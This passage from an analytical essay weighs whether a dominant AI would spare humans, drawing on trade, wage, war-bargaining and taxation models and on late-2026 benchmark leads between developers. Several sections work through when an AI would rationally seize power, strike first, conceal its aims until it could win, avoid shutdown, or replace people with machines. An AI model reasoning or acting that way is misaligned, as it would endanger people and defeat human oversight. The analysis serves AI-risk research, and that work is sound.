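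Arnault does give millions to charity, though, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that a superintelligence might care at least a little about what happens to people. If so, even a faint preference for human survival might be enough for an AI to give up 4.5 parts in ten billion of its income. Yudkowsky's own figures suggest that keeping people alive would take little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

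Yudkowsky is right that an AI would need a motive to spare Earth, however little it gave up by doing so. His calculation is therefore a good answer to people who rely only on the size of the solar system, but a weaker answer to Christiano. Sparing Earth would also take more than giving up some sunlight. The AI's solar collectors would have to give off the energy they absorbed as heat, which would warm Earth on top of its normal sunlight unless the AI directed it elsewhere. The AI might also want Earth's metals.

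### Ants and honeyguides

"We don't trade with ants" is a common reply to the hope that AI will trade with people. The usual explanation is that ants are so weak that people can take whatever they want from them. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that this explanation is wrong because most of what ants could offer is work, which nobody can get by killing them. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops, or carry glue to a crack in a wall.

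Grace estimates what it would cost to have ants sweep the floor of a small cafeteria. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. Grace raises this to $5 to tempt the ants away from foraging. A colony of meat ants might strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small marsupial, in three weeks, carrying off about 70 grams a day. Grace guesses that the crumbs on the cafeteria floor weigh less than 50 grams, so a colony could sweep it for about $5 a day. Human cleaners in the United States charge around $35 an hour.

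On this account, the obstacle to trading with ants is communication. People can't tell ants what they want or promise them something in return, and an ant may not remember a bargain for five minutes. If ants could understand even that leaving the kitchen would get them a plate of honey in the garden, they would eat better and people would buy less poison. An AI could talk to people, so Grace thinks the comparison with ants is misleading.

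Grace's argument is a good one against the idea that a large gap in power rules out trade. Some of the jobs on her list, such as spying, need more than a shared language, since an ant would also have to understand what it was looking for. But a shared language would be enough for plenty of simpler jobs.

The greater honeyguide, an African bird that eats beeswax, provides a real test. It knows where wild bees nest but can't easily get at the wax. People can calm the bees with smoke and chop the nest open, but they have trouble finding nests. The bird calls to a honey-hunter and flies from tree to tree towards a nest. The hunter then takes the honey, and the bird eats the wax.

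People can ask honeyguides to lead them to bees' nests. In *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016) tested a call that Yao honey-hunters in Mozambique use to attract the birds, a loud trill followed by a grunt. During experimental honey hunts, they played recordings of this call, of ordinary human words and of another bird. Compared with the other sounds, the honey-hunters' call raised the chance that a honeyguide would lead them from about 33% to 66%, and the chance of finding a nest this way from 17% to 54%. Nobody trains or coerces the birds, according to the University of Cambridge's *How honeyguide birds talk to people* (2016).

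This supports Grace's claim that a signal can make trade possible between very unequal partners. But honeyguides also have something that people can't easily get for themselves. *Mutualism and Manipulation in Hadza-Honeyguide Interactions* found that the birds increased Hadza hunters' rate of finding nests in Tanzania by 560%, and estimated that the Hadza got 8 to 10% of their diet with the birds' help.

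The Hadza did not actively repay honeyguides. They hid, buried or burned honeycomb to keep the birds hungry so that they would guide again. But *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini* found that all 77 hunters who used honeyguides reported rewarding them, and only four had ever hidden wax. More than half wanted to encourage the bird to guide them again, and 45% wanted to return the favour. So the bird's share depends partly on local custom, which the bird has little power to change.

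Another 30% of the Eswatini hunters rewarded honeyguides partly because they feared that an unrewarded bird might lead them to a snake or another dangerous animal. *To Bees or Not to Bees* found no sign that honeyguides punish people this way, though it had only four cases of birds leading people to animals other than bees. If the birds don't do this, some of them are getting rewards partly because hunters mistakenly fear punishment.

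These partnerships can also end. Van der Wal, Spottiswoode and colleagues (2022) report in *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* that cooperation with honeyguides has disappeared from many parts of Africa in recent generations, and that people still rely heavily on wild honey and the birds in only a few areas. In Australia, orcas herded whales towards human hunters for nearly a century in return for a share of the meat. That partnership ended when European settlers forced the Indigenous people out of the area, even though the orcas were as useful as before.

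Grace accepts that people might eventually become less useful to AI than ants could be to us, because an AI might do everything people do. People could still have niche uses for a while, since an AI might become very powerful long before it was better than people at every task. This leaves open how long such work would last and how well it would pay.

### Human wages when AI can do all work

The economists Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's model as a formal version of the argument about ants. Restrepo assumes that AI can do every kind of valuable work if it has enough computing power, or compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. Once AI can do all the work that growth depends on, compute and human labour simply add together. In the simplest case, total output is

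Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the available compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all human work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. A worker earns the value of the compute that he or she saves. Suppose that replacing a bookkeeper for an hour would use compute that could earn $30 elsewhere. Employers would then pay the bookkeeper up to $30 an hour, even though an AI could do the job. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) has a similar result, in which the wage of workers whom AI can replace equals the price of AI while firms are switching over.

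People's share of total income would still shrink towards zero as compute grew. Restrepo cites an estimate that the economy could eventually perform 10⁵⁴ operations a second, and puts a human brain at no more than about 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total computing power.

Workers could still earn a good income if wages were a tiny share of an enormous economy. Restrepo argues that total wages would be no lower than before AI, because workers could always set up a zone without it and produce what they used to produce. Like Ricardo's argument, this relies on the weaker party having the option of being left alone. It has the same weakness, as Restrepo acknowledges, because workers in the zone would need land and energy that the AI economy might want.

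Matthew Barnett develops that problem in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), where AGI means artificial general intelligence, or AI that can replace people in every task. A version of his model has output

Y = T × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

where T is the level of technology, L is labour (including AI workers), K is buildings and machines, W is land, and a, b and c add up to 1. If labour and machines both grow n-fold while land stays fixed, the wage changes by a factor of n⁻ᶜ. With c at 0.1, a thousandfold expansion halves the wage unless technology doubles to make up for it.

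Barnett expects technological progress to hold wages up for a while, but not forever. Growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. These are his personal estimates, not outputs of the model.

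In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved and the resulting shortage of labor pushed wages back up. AI workers would replace this floor with the cost of running a machine. Suppose crops store about 1% of the sunlight that falls on them and solar panels convert about 20%. The land that feeds one person, at 100 watts, could then supply machines with about 2,000 watts. If those machines did more valuable work than the person, their owner could afford to pay more for the land.

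Restrepo is more hopeful, because AI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land. He adds that even if wages fell, the total of wages and land rents would still rise, and people own the land. But this would not help people who own no land.

People need tools as well as land, and investors might stop paying for tools that help workers if machines working alone earned more. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows that the effect on wages depends on how easily AI can replace labour. Beyond one threshold, more AI reduces labour's share of income. Wages start to fall only beyond a higher threshold, so workers could get richer for some time while their share shrank. The economist Anton Korinek says in his talk *The Economics of Transformative AI* that wages will probably rise until automation reaches a certain point and then suddenly collapse. Rising wages would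 therefore be weak evidence that wages will stay high.

Human wages stay above subsistence as long as the machines that could replace a worker cost more to run than the worker costs to keep alive. This is most likely when compute is scarce, the job takes a lot of compute to automate, and food stays cheap because AI has little use for farmland. Some customers may also insist on a human, as they might for live music or companionship, but those customers are mostly other people, who need an income to pay for it.

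Even if trade paid people well, it would give a dominant AI little reason for restraint. In Restrepo's simplest case, workers receive everything they add to output, so the owners of the compute earn the same amount, A × Q, with or without them. Restrepo writes that today's economy would collapse if half of us stopped working, but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". If land were scarce, the owners could even gain if people disappeared. The model also assumes that employers compete for workers, whereas a single AI that controlled all the compute could pay people barely more than they could earn by working for one another.

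Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that full automation would probably make most people much better off even if wages collapsed, because they could live on other income, such as investment returns. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate work, so they have a stake in this conclusion, but the economic point is sound, just as a retired person with a good pension doesn't need a job. However, pensions and shares are valuable only while someone enforces the owner's claim to them, and a dominant AI could refuse to pay.

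## Whether threats, exit or patience restrain a stronger agent

A dominant AI that cared about no one and gained nothing from trading with people might still leave them alone if an attack was too risky, if they could move elsewhere, or if it would earn more over time by letting them live and work.

The "basic AI drives" that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described were an early version of instrumental convergence. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, thought these drives were much less threatening in an AI that might lose a conflict with humanity. A lower chance of success makes a takeover less likely to work, and it also gives the AI less reason to try. In symbols, the AI attacks only if

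pW + (1 − p)L > K

where p is its chance of winning, and W, L and K are the values it puts on winning, losing and cooperating. If W is 100, L is 0 and K is 60, the AI needs more than a 60% chance of winning. An AI with a 50% chance would not try, so people would be safer than the 50% suggests.

People can also make cooperation more attractive. Shulman suggested building AIs whose demands are easy to satisfy, and Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such demands to hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure that people don't have to. If cooperation gave an AI 95% of what it could get by winning a conflict, even a 90% chance of winning would not be enough reason to fight.

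Satiating an AI's preferences works less well if the AI wants as many paperclips as possible, because 1% of the world's metal would make only about 1% of the paperclips that all of it would. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* also warns that a government can become less stable when it meets the basic needs of people who fundamentally oppose it.

The value of cooperating can also fall suddenly. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI that expects its developers to replace it might act against them even if it isn't sure its plan would work. If being replaced would leave it with 2% of what winning would, a 3% chance of winning is enough. A dominant AI's chance of winning is always close to 100%, so the risk of losing hardly restrains it.

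### How much the weaker side can keep

Even an AI that would almost certainly win a war could do better by avoiding one, because wars destroy things. The bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995, treats the two sides as dividing something worth 1 in total. If the stronger side wins everything with probability p, and fighting costs it c, it can expect p − c from a war. It will accept any deal that gives it at least that much, so the most the weaker side can keep is

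1 − (p − c) = 1 − p + c

With p at 0.99 and c at 0.02, this comes to 3%. One percentage point comes from the stronger side's chance of losing, and two come from its cost of fighting.

The 3% is a maximum, and people might get much less. They have only a 1% chance of winning, so if fighting costs them more than 1% of the total, they would do better to accept nothing than to fight. An AI that made one offer and refused to discuss it could keep nearly everything.

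People might be able to live on a tiny share of the Sun's light. Earth receives only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of it, according to Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. The Sun should shine for roughly another five billion years. If an AI wanted all of that light, a war that delayed its solar collectors by a little over two years would deprive it of about as much as leaving Earth its sunlight for those five billion years. Eight billion people could perhaps cause such a delay, but they would have to convince the AI of this beforehand, and the AI might be able to build and fight at the same time.

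*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies the bargaining model only to AIs with roughly human-level power. Goldstein thinks such models don't apply to people who step on ant-hills, because the cost of conflict shrinks as the gap in power grows. In the formula, the AI's chance of winning (p) approaches 1 and its cost of conflict (c) approaches 0, so the most that people can keep approaches nothing.

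People can keep a larger share only by improving their chance of winning or increasing the AI's losses from a war. If they could make the AI lose the equivalent of a fifth of what is at stake, they could keep up to 21% even if the AI had a 99% chance of winning. A small nuclear state protects itself in much the same way. But Goldstein points out that data centres may be in cities, so people might be unable to destroy an AI's computers without killing other people.

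### Why a bargain might fail

The model predicts peace only if the two sides agree on who would probably win and trust each other to keep to a deal. *Conflict*, part of the AI Safety Book textbook, also identifies the lack of such agreement and trust as obstacles to peace.

Suppose a war would destroy 20% of the total. If both sides think the AI has an even chance of winning, each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the total from fighting, and any division that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both than war. But suppose the AI puts its own chance at 80%, and people put theirs at 60%. The AI then expects 0.64 from fighting and people expect 0.48. These add up to 1.12, which is more than the whole, so no division can satisfy both.

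Goldstein thinks disagreements of this kind are especially likely between people and AIs. Test scores don't predict an AI's chance of winning a war, nobody has fought an AI before, and much of the fighting might take place inside computer networks. Either side could also bluff. Many people may assume that AIs will always be docile, and so see nothing to negotiate. A dominant AI might then have to use force to prove its strength.

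Trust is a harder problem if the AI keeps getting stronger. Suppose people and the AI divide one unit of resources a year for eleven years. A war would destroy a fifth of the resources from then on and give the winner the rest. People have an even chance of winning a war this year but only a 1% chance in any later year.

If people fight now, they can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 11 = 4.4. If they wait, the AI can expect 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792 a year from a later war, so it will leave them at most about 0.21 a year for the last ten years. Even if it gave them everything this year, their total would be about 3.1. They would do better to attack now, and an AI that could see this would have a reason to attack first.

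Goldstein's examples of preventive attacks include Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor. He also cites Fearon's finding that rational opponents may still be able to avoid war when power shifts gradually, which makes sudden jumps in AI ability especially dangerous. Some concessions would themselves shift power and so change what each side could demand next. For example, an AI would become weaker if it accepted an off switch and stronger if it won the right to improve itself.

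Bengio and colleagues think negotiation needs a balance of power, so they expect a deal with a self-preserving AI to last only until the AI can take over. They also think it would be rational for a weaker AI to hide its aims until then. People might therefore see no reason to act while they could still win.

Opponents at war can still limit the fighting, for example by sparing cities or not using poison gas. In one of Goldstein's examples, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war, but a side that holds back against an all-out opponent gets nothing. Each will therefore hold back only if it expects the other to. Countries can limit their wars partly because each could attack the other's cities and civilians in return, but an AI may have neither.

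Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory, possibly in Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each human city to a computing cluster. He also favours measuring AI abilities better and limiting how fast they grow. These ideas could help while people and AIs are fairly evenly matched. The list would be an empty threat against a dominant AI unless people could still reach the clusters.

### Shutdown as a threat and a provocation

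The most obvious threat people can make against an AI is to switch it off, but this also gives the AI a reason to attack. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models the choice. While the AI cooperates, it earns 1 in each period, but people shut it down for good with probability q per period. It can instead take over immediately, which means paying a cost C and giving up one period's earnings, and then run undisturbed for ever. With a discount factor of γ, its two options are worth:

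- Cooperating: 1 / (1 − γ(1 − q))
- Taking over: γ / (1 − γ) − C

If γ is 0.99 and q is 1%, cooperating is worth 50.25 and taking over is worth 99 − C. The AI therefore takes over if doing so costs less than 48.75 periods' earnings. If γ is 0.9 and q is 10%, it takes over only if the cost is below about 3.7. If γ is 0.5 and q is 50%, it would not take over even if doing so were free.

Patience makes this AI more dangerous, because a patient AI puts more value on the future it would lose if shut down. Saklakov also argues that no peaceful arrangement is stable if the AI would lose nothing by taking over, since people who understood its incentives would try to shut it down first.

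These results depend heavily on the assumption that every takeover succeeds. Suppose instead that a failed attempt leaves the AI with no further earnings, and that C is 1. When γ is 0.99 and q is 1%, a takeover with probability x of success is worth 99x − 1. This is more than 50.25 only if x is above about 52%, so even a very patient AI would hold back if it thought it would probably lose.

Making shutdown less likely also gives the AI less reason to take over. If q falls from 1% to 0.1%, cooperating is worth about 91, and the AI takes over only if the cost is below about 8. If people would never shut it down, it prefers to cooperate even when a takeover costs nothing. But this is partly because the AI in the model earns the same amount before and after taking over. A real AI might also want to seize land or computers, and people who had given up the off switch would have one less defence.

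### Sanctions and flight

The economist Henry Thompson reaches a more hopeful conclusion about patience in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (revised June 2026). The AI in the paper gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make paperclips from zinc that people own. Thompson examines four games and gives people a weaker position in each one.

In the opening game, people can still punish the AI. The AI can buy zinc, or steal it and risk a sanction such as a fine, a limit on its electricity or the loss of its internet access. A harsh enough sanction makes buying the better choice, but only if people would impose it, which they will do only if it costs them less than the theft. Suppose the AI steals zinc worth 5, and recovering the zinc and punishing the AI would cost people 8. They would let the theft pass, and an AI that knew this could keep stealing small amounts. Governments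 do sometimes punish petty theft at a loss to deter the next thief, but a game with only one theft leaves this out.

Even when an AI is too strong to punish, people may be able to move to territory that another AI controls. The local AI then has a reason to "skim", or take little enough that people stay. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which AIs compete by robbing people less. Exit restrains the local AI only if the other AI would take less than the local one otherwise would, perhaps because it needs less of a resource such as zinc, and if the AIs don't collude, since that would leave people with nowhere better to go.

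People also have to be able to leave. They can take their skills and some of their equipment with them, but not a mine or a farm. A ruler who is losing people can close the border instead of treating them better. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, after around three million people had left for the West.

### Taxing people instead of robbing them

An AI might hold back even if people had nowhere to go, because it wanted what they would produce next year. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson. Olson argued that a bandit who settles down and rules a territory takes less at a time than one passing through, because the settled bandit wants his victims to have something worth taking next time.

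Let S be what the AI gets by seizing everything at once, and s what it gets in each later period from people who have little left and little reason to work. If it taxes them instead, it gets T in every period. The two policies are worth:

- Seizing: S + γs / (1 − γ)
- Taxing: T / (1 − γ)

Multiplying both by 1 − γ shows that taxing is at least as good when T ≥ (1 − γ)S + γs. Rearranged, this is

γ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

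If S is 10, T is 4 and s is 1, the discount factor must be at least 6/9, or about 0.67. The same condition determines whether an AI skims in the flight game, where T is what it skims and s is what it can still take after people have left.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough to tax people rather than seize everything, because a digital system with backups has no natural lifespan. But a patient AI may still doubt that it will stay in power. If its discount factor is 0.99 but it has a 40% chance of losing control in each period, it should value next period's income at only 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.59, of this period's. That is below the threshold of 0.67, so it would seize everything while it could. Threatening to overthrow an AI that lives by taxing people could therefore make it treat them worse.

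Thompson also warns against building AIs that care only about the near future, which some safety researchers have proposed to make them less likely to seek power. Saklakov's model gives that proposal some support, since a sufficiently short-sighted AI in the model never takes over. The two results are compatible because Saklakov's AI is deciding whether to seize power, while Thompson's already has it. Short-sightedness could make a takeover less likely but more harmful if it happened anyway.

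An AI might gain by limiting its own tax. Suppose people who fear arbitrary seizure produce 8 units, and the AI takes half. If a fixed limit of 40% encouraged them to produce 12, the AI would get 4.8 units instead of 4. But people would have to believe that the limit would last. Parliament was strong enough to enforce the limits that English monarchs accepted on their power after 1688.

The protection in this game is also quite weak. Thompson says the same reasoning would apply if the AI enslaved people. A patient AI would give its slaves food, health care and education if this increased what it could extract from them, and would avoid torture that reduced their output. But slave owners often used violence to make people work harder, so self-interest rules out only cruelty that reduces what the AI can extract.

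### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last game, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything, so it has no future taxes to protect. People produce only enough to live on, because the AI would steal any surplus. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay people before they make it. The idea comes from the economist Peter Leeson's work on west central Africa before colonial rule, where traders strong enough to rob producers often gave them credit instead, paying first and collecting the goods later.

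Suppose trade is worth E to the AI if the zinc arrives immediately, and leaving people alone and using its time elsewhere is worth I. Paying in advance is worthwhile if γE is at least I, where γ is now the value the AI places on a delayed delivery relative to an immediate one. With E at 5 and I at 4, γ must be at least 0.8. A less patient AI ignores people, who remain poor. Thompson says people fare worse in this game than under the tax, but when the AI pays, under his payoffs they get as much as they would from ordinary trade.

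People wouldn't have to organise a strike for this to work, since each person already has a reason not to pile up goods that the AI would steal. But they can withhold only what they haven't yet made, and the AI can take existing land, mines and power stations at any time. In the game, the AI can also steal from people, trade with them or ignore them, but it can't force them to work, which slave owners did without having to pay in advance.

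### When the AI can replace people

Taxing people makes sense for the AI only while they are a better source of zinc than the alternatives. Thompson defends the assumption that they are by appealing to comparative advantage, since the AI's computing power might be worth more for designing nanomachines than for mining. But the AI might not need much computing power to run simple mining machines, and those machines could use the land that people occupy.

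The model's result depends on how much the AI gets after a seizure. In Thompson's version, s is low because people who have lost everything produce little. If the AI instead replaced the people on their land with its own machines, and these yielded 6 per period, the condition for taxing would become γ ≥ (10 − 4)/(10 − 6) = 1.5. A discount factor is always below 1, so no amount of patience would stop the AI from seizing everything. The table gives the total value of each policy to the AI.

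| Discount factor | Tax people (4 per period) | Seize, then take what people still make (1 per period) | Seize, then use machines (6 per period) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 11 | 16 |
| 0.67 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 19 | 64 |
| 0.99 | 400 | 109 | 604 |

If an AI can replace people with machines, patience strengthens the case for seizing over taxing. The advantage of seizing grows from 8 at a discount factor of 0.5 to 204 at 0.99, so seizing would still be worthwhile for a patient AI even if building the machines and removing the people took more resources. Thompson and Saklakov reach opposite conclusions about patience because a patient AI gives more weight to its future income, which an attack could either reduce or increase.

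The figure of 6 is illustrative, and machines might yield much less for a long time. If they yielded 3, a patient enough AI would still tax people, but its discount factor would have to be at least 0.86 instead of 0.67. People would therefore lose some protection before machines overtook them. An AI that expected better machines could also tax people in the meantime and seize their land later.

Thompson mentions an argument by the economist Joshua Gans that a paperclip-making AI might limit its ambitions because it could not control the other AIs it would need to gather resources. The same problem might discourage an AI from replacing people with intelligent substitutes, but it could probably control simpler machines such as excavators.

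*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) argues that machines would be much cheaper and more reliable than people at physical work, and that a superintelligence would not need forced human mental work either. If so, the AI would have little reason to preserve people as taxpayers. The paper still suggests that an AI would probably not see people as a threat to its resources, since even selfish humans set aside large areas for conservation. That may be right, but it assumes the AI values something other than people's output.

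Thompson thinks a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal from people, and that if its activities harmed them, they might be able to pay it to stop. But an AI that doesn't need human labour might still want human land. It is also unclear what people could pay with, since the AI could take anything they owned that it wanted.

Governments that live on oil revenue are in a somewhat similar position, because they depend less on taxing their citizens' work. Many still spend heavily on their citizens, partly to prevent unrest. People therefore have some protection even when the government doesn't need their labour, but only because they can still cause trouble.

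No detailed published reply to Thompson seems to have appeared. In the Marginal Revolution post *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen reproduced the abstract of an earlier version of the paper and welcomed it as a contribution to a literature that needs more formal models, but he did not assess its argument.

Replacement also weakens two of Thompson's other games. An AI whose machines made better use of the land would benefit if people fled, and one that could make zinc more cheaply itself would not pay people for it in advance. Sanctions could still work, because they harm the AI instead of withholding something it needs. But in the example with machines and a discount factor of 0.99, people would have to be able to inflict damage worth more than 204, over twenty times what the AI could seize from them at once.

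## Whether a dominant AI would have rivals

Another strong AI could do that much damage more easily than people could, so Hall's exception for other AIs depends on whether such rivals would exist. They could come from other developers, or be the dominant AI's own copies or successors. There might also be powerful agents that it can't see, such as older civilisations.

Whether another AI would count as a rival depends largely on how far behind the leader it is.

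### From months to capability

People usually describe one developer's lead over another in months, but what a month is worth depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles every D months, a developer that is L months ahead has an AI more capable by a factor of

2^(L/D)

A three-month lead would make the leading AI 1.26 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every nine months, and 8 times as capable if it doubles every month. If capability doubled every day, a one-week lead would make the leader 128 times as capable. Capability has no agreed unit, so it may help to think of these multiples as the ratio between the amounts of skilled work the two AIs could do.

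The ratio between the leading AI developer's capabilities and a follower's grows only if progress speeds up or if the leader improves faster than the follower. If both developers' AIs double in capability every nine months, a leader that starts 1.26 times ahead stays 1.26 times ahead. Amadori and colleagues describe a belief that once AI does most AI research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow. For the ratio, this requires one of those two conditions.

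Suppose two developers' AIs go from doubling in capability every nine months to doubling every month, but the leader's speeds up three months earlier. In those three months, the leader's AI becomes eight times as capable and the follower's only 1.26 times, so the ratio between them rises from 1.26 to 8. It then stays at 8 until one of them speeds up again. Automated research could plausibly cause such a speed-up, and the developer with the best AI researcher would benefit first. The three-month gap is fixed in this calculation, but followers can shorten it by learning from the leader.

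### Hanson and Yudkowsky on local and global takeoff

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson have long disagreed about whether takeoff would be local, with one project getting far ahead of the rest of the world, or global, with many AIs improving together. Yudkowsky (2013) describes both possibilities in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, paraphrasing Hanson's view.

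He first asks why the leading country isn't vastly richer than the next one, if knowledge helps people find more knowledge. His answer is that knowledge crosses borders. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, because China could easily adopt what others had already discovered. Human ancestors did pull far ahead of chimpanzees, because genes for better brains didn't spread from one species to the other. The dispute is partly about whether advances would spread between AI projects, as knowledge does between countries, or stay within one project, as genes stay within a species.

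Takeoff is more likely to be local if there are few leading projects, if they keep their research secret, and if their AIs are so different that an improvement to one is useless to another. A sharp jump in ability near the end would also help the leader. In Yudkowsky's example, a project only seven days ahead could use those days to shut down or restrict its competitors.

Takeoff is more likely to be global, with many AIs advancing together, if AIs are similar enough to trade improvements. An AI that invented something useful might gain more by selling it to thousands of others than by keeping it, much as a novelist gains more by selling a book than by being its only reader. The leader on a hard problem would be only slightly ahead of its nearest rival.

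Yudkowsky leans towards a local takeoff, mainly because he expects AIs to get very large returns from improving themselves. He compares this to a nuclear reactor, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split k more atoms on average. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It would have doubled every tenth of a second if a few of the neutrons hadn't emerged late. Building chip factories might similarly delay an AI that needed better hardware, but not one that could keep improving its own software.

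Yudkowsky also gives a deliberately extreme case. If a simple trick produced superintelligence five seconds after someone found it, the runner-up would be unlikely to find it within the same five seconds. That is true, but the two men disagree about whether AI research contains anything like such a trick. Yudkowsky does concede that a global takeoff is not completely unthinkable, partly because chess programs improved faster once developers shared their code.

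Some of his conditions have changed since 2013. The leading systems are now mostly language models built along similar lines, and a developer can train its own model on the answers of a competitor's model (distillation). Both developments support Hanson's view. But Yudkowsky's view is supported by the fact that only a few companies have models close to the best, and they keep much of their research secret.

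A global takeoff would leave the leading AI with rivals, but it would not make people strong. As Yudkowsky points out, a new algorithm that improves AIs can't be installed in a human brain.

### Doubts about a decisive lead

In his 2014 book, Bostrom argues that whether a leading AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage depends partly on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the usual gap between competitors. In past races for important technologies, the runner-up typically arrived a few months to a few years after the leader. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. If takeoff lasted only days or weeks, the leading project would almost certainly finish before the next one started. If it lasted months or a few years, the leader might finish first or several projects might go through takeoff at the same time. If it lasted decades, several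 projects would probably go through it at the same time.

The United States did not use its four-year monopoly on nuclear weapons to take over the world. Bostrom thinks an AI might be less hesitant, because it need not have the scruples, internal quarrels and aversion to risk that restrain governments.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a leader would get far enough ahead to dominate its rivals. They divide AI progress into numbered levels of capability. Advocates of racing seem to assume that at some level an AI can dominate everyone one level below. The paper considers it more plausible that an AI at level 30 could dominate opponents at level 15, but not those just behind it. If each level were a doubling, a fifteen-level lead would take more than eleven years at nine months per doubling, but only fifteen months at one month per doubling. Their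 argument is therefore much stronger if progress stays near the slower pace.

They give several reasons why large leads are hard to get:

- Followers can often catch up for less than the leader spends on moving ahead, partly through distillation.
- Military strength depends on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and robotics may progress too slowly for AI to manufacture them quickly.
- States can steal the leader's model. On a five-level scale of security, where the top level could withstand the best-resourced state attackers, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three.
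- A state that expected to lose everything might sabotage the leader's data centres or bomb them.

These are good reasons to doubt that one country would come to dominate the others, which is the paper's subject, but they apply less well to an AI that escapes its developer's control. A government that steals a copy of the leading AI has a rival to the original if the copy obeys whoever runs it. But if the AI is secretly pursuing its own goals, the theft may only give it another computer to run on.

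Sabotage has a different weakness. Governments would have to recognise the danger while the AI still depended on data centres that they could reach.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider an intelligence explosion, in which each AI quickly builds a better one. They argue that such rapid progress makes people more likely to lose control of AI, in which case no country would have a decisive advantage. This is a sound argument against racing, but it doesn't show that a dominant AI would have rivals, because the AI might then have the decisive advantage instead.

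In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report that Fearon, whose bargaining model of war Goldstein applied to AI, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. They aren't sure anyone can judge this, because people who speculate about it may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

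They also observe that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. A leading AI might therefore not know whether it had a rival. It could miss a strong system in a secret laboratory, or hold back for fear of one that didn't exist.

### The gaps in late 2026

The best public evidence on current leads comes from tests of released models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. It launched a harder version of the index on 27 October 2026. The table gives each leading developer's highest score on that day and three weeks later.

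| Developer | 27 October | 17 November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | 57 (GPT-6 Astra) | 62 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google | 50 (Gemini 4 Argon) | 60 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

The November scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The lead changed hands twice in those three weeks. Google was eight points behind on 27 October and took first place the next day with Gemini 4 Carbon, which was then open only to selected users. Anthropic regained the lead with Fable 5.2.

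How models rank also depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and biology, but found it weak at software engineering.

Narrow leads that keep changing hands are evidence that a dominant AI would have rivals, at least if it emerged from competition like today's. An Anthropic pitch deck that Amadori and colleagues quote predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". No such gap has opened among the leading three so far, although the later cycles have barely begun. A small difference in index scores is also a poor measure of the difference in power, because two models could score almost the same while only one could break into a well-defended computer network.

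Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. The best of them in the October ranking, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, and its developer had not yet released the weights. It trailed the leader by 12 points, compared with 3 on the previous version of the index. The models had not changed, so the old tests probably made open models look closer than they were. The new index relies mostly on private questions or answers, which are harder to prepare for. This suggests that a dominant AI would have a few strong rivals owned by large companies, rather than thousands run by independent groups.

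Developers also have models that outsiders can't test. GeekRadar reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) that an internal OpenAI model disproved a major conjecture in topology. The Record reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026) that an internal Claude model found new results on cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. Published scores therefore show only the minimum of what each company's models can do. The untested models could equally hide a large lead or a close competitor, so they mostly add uncertainty.

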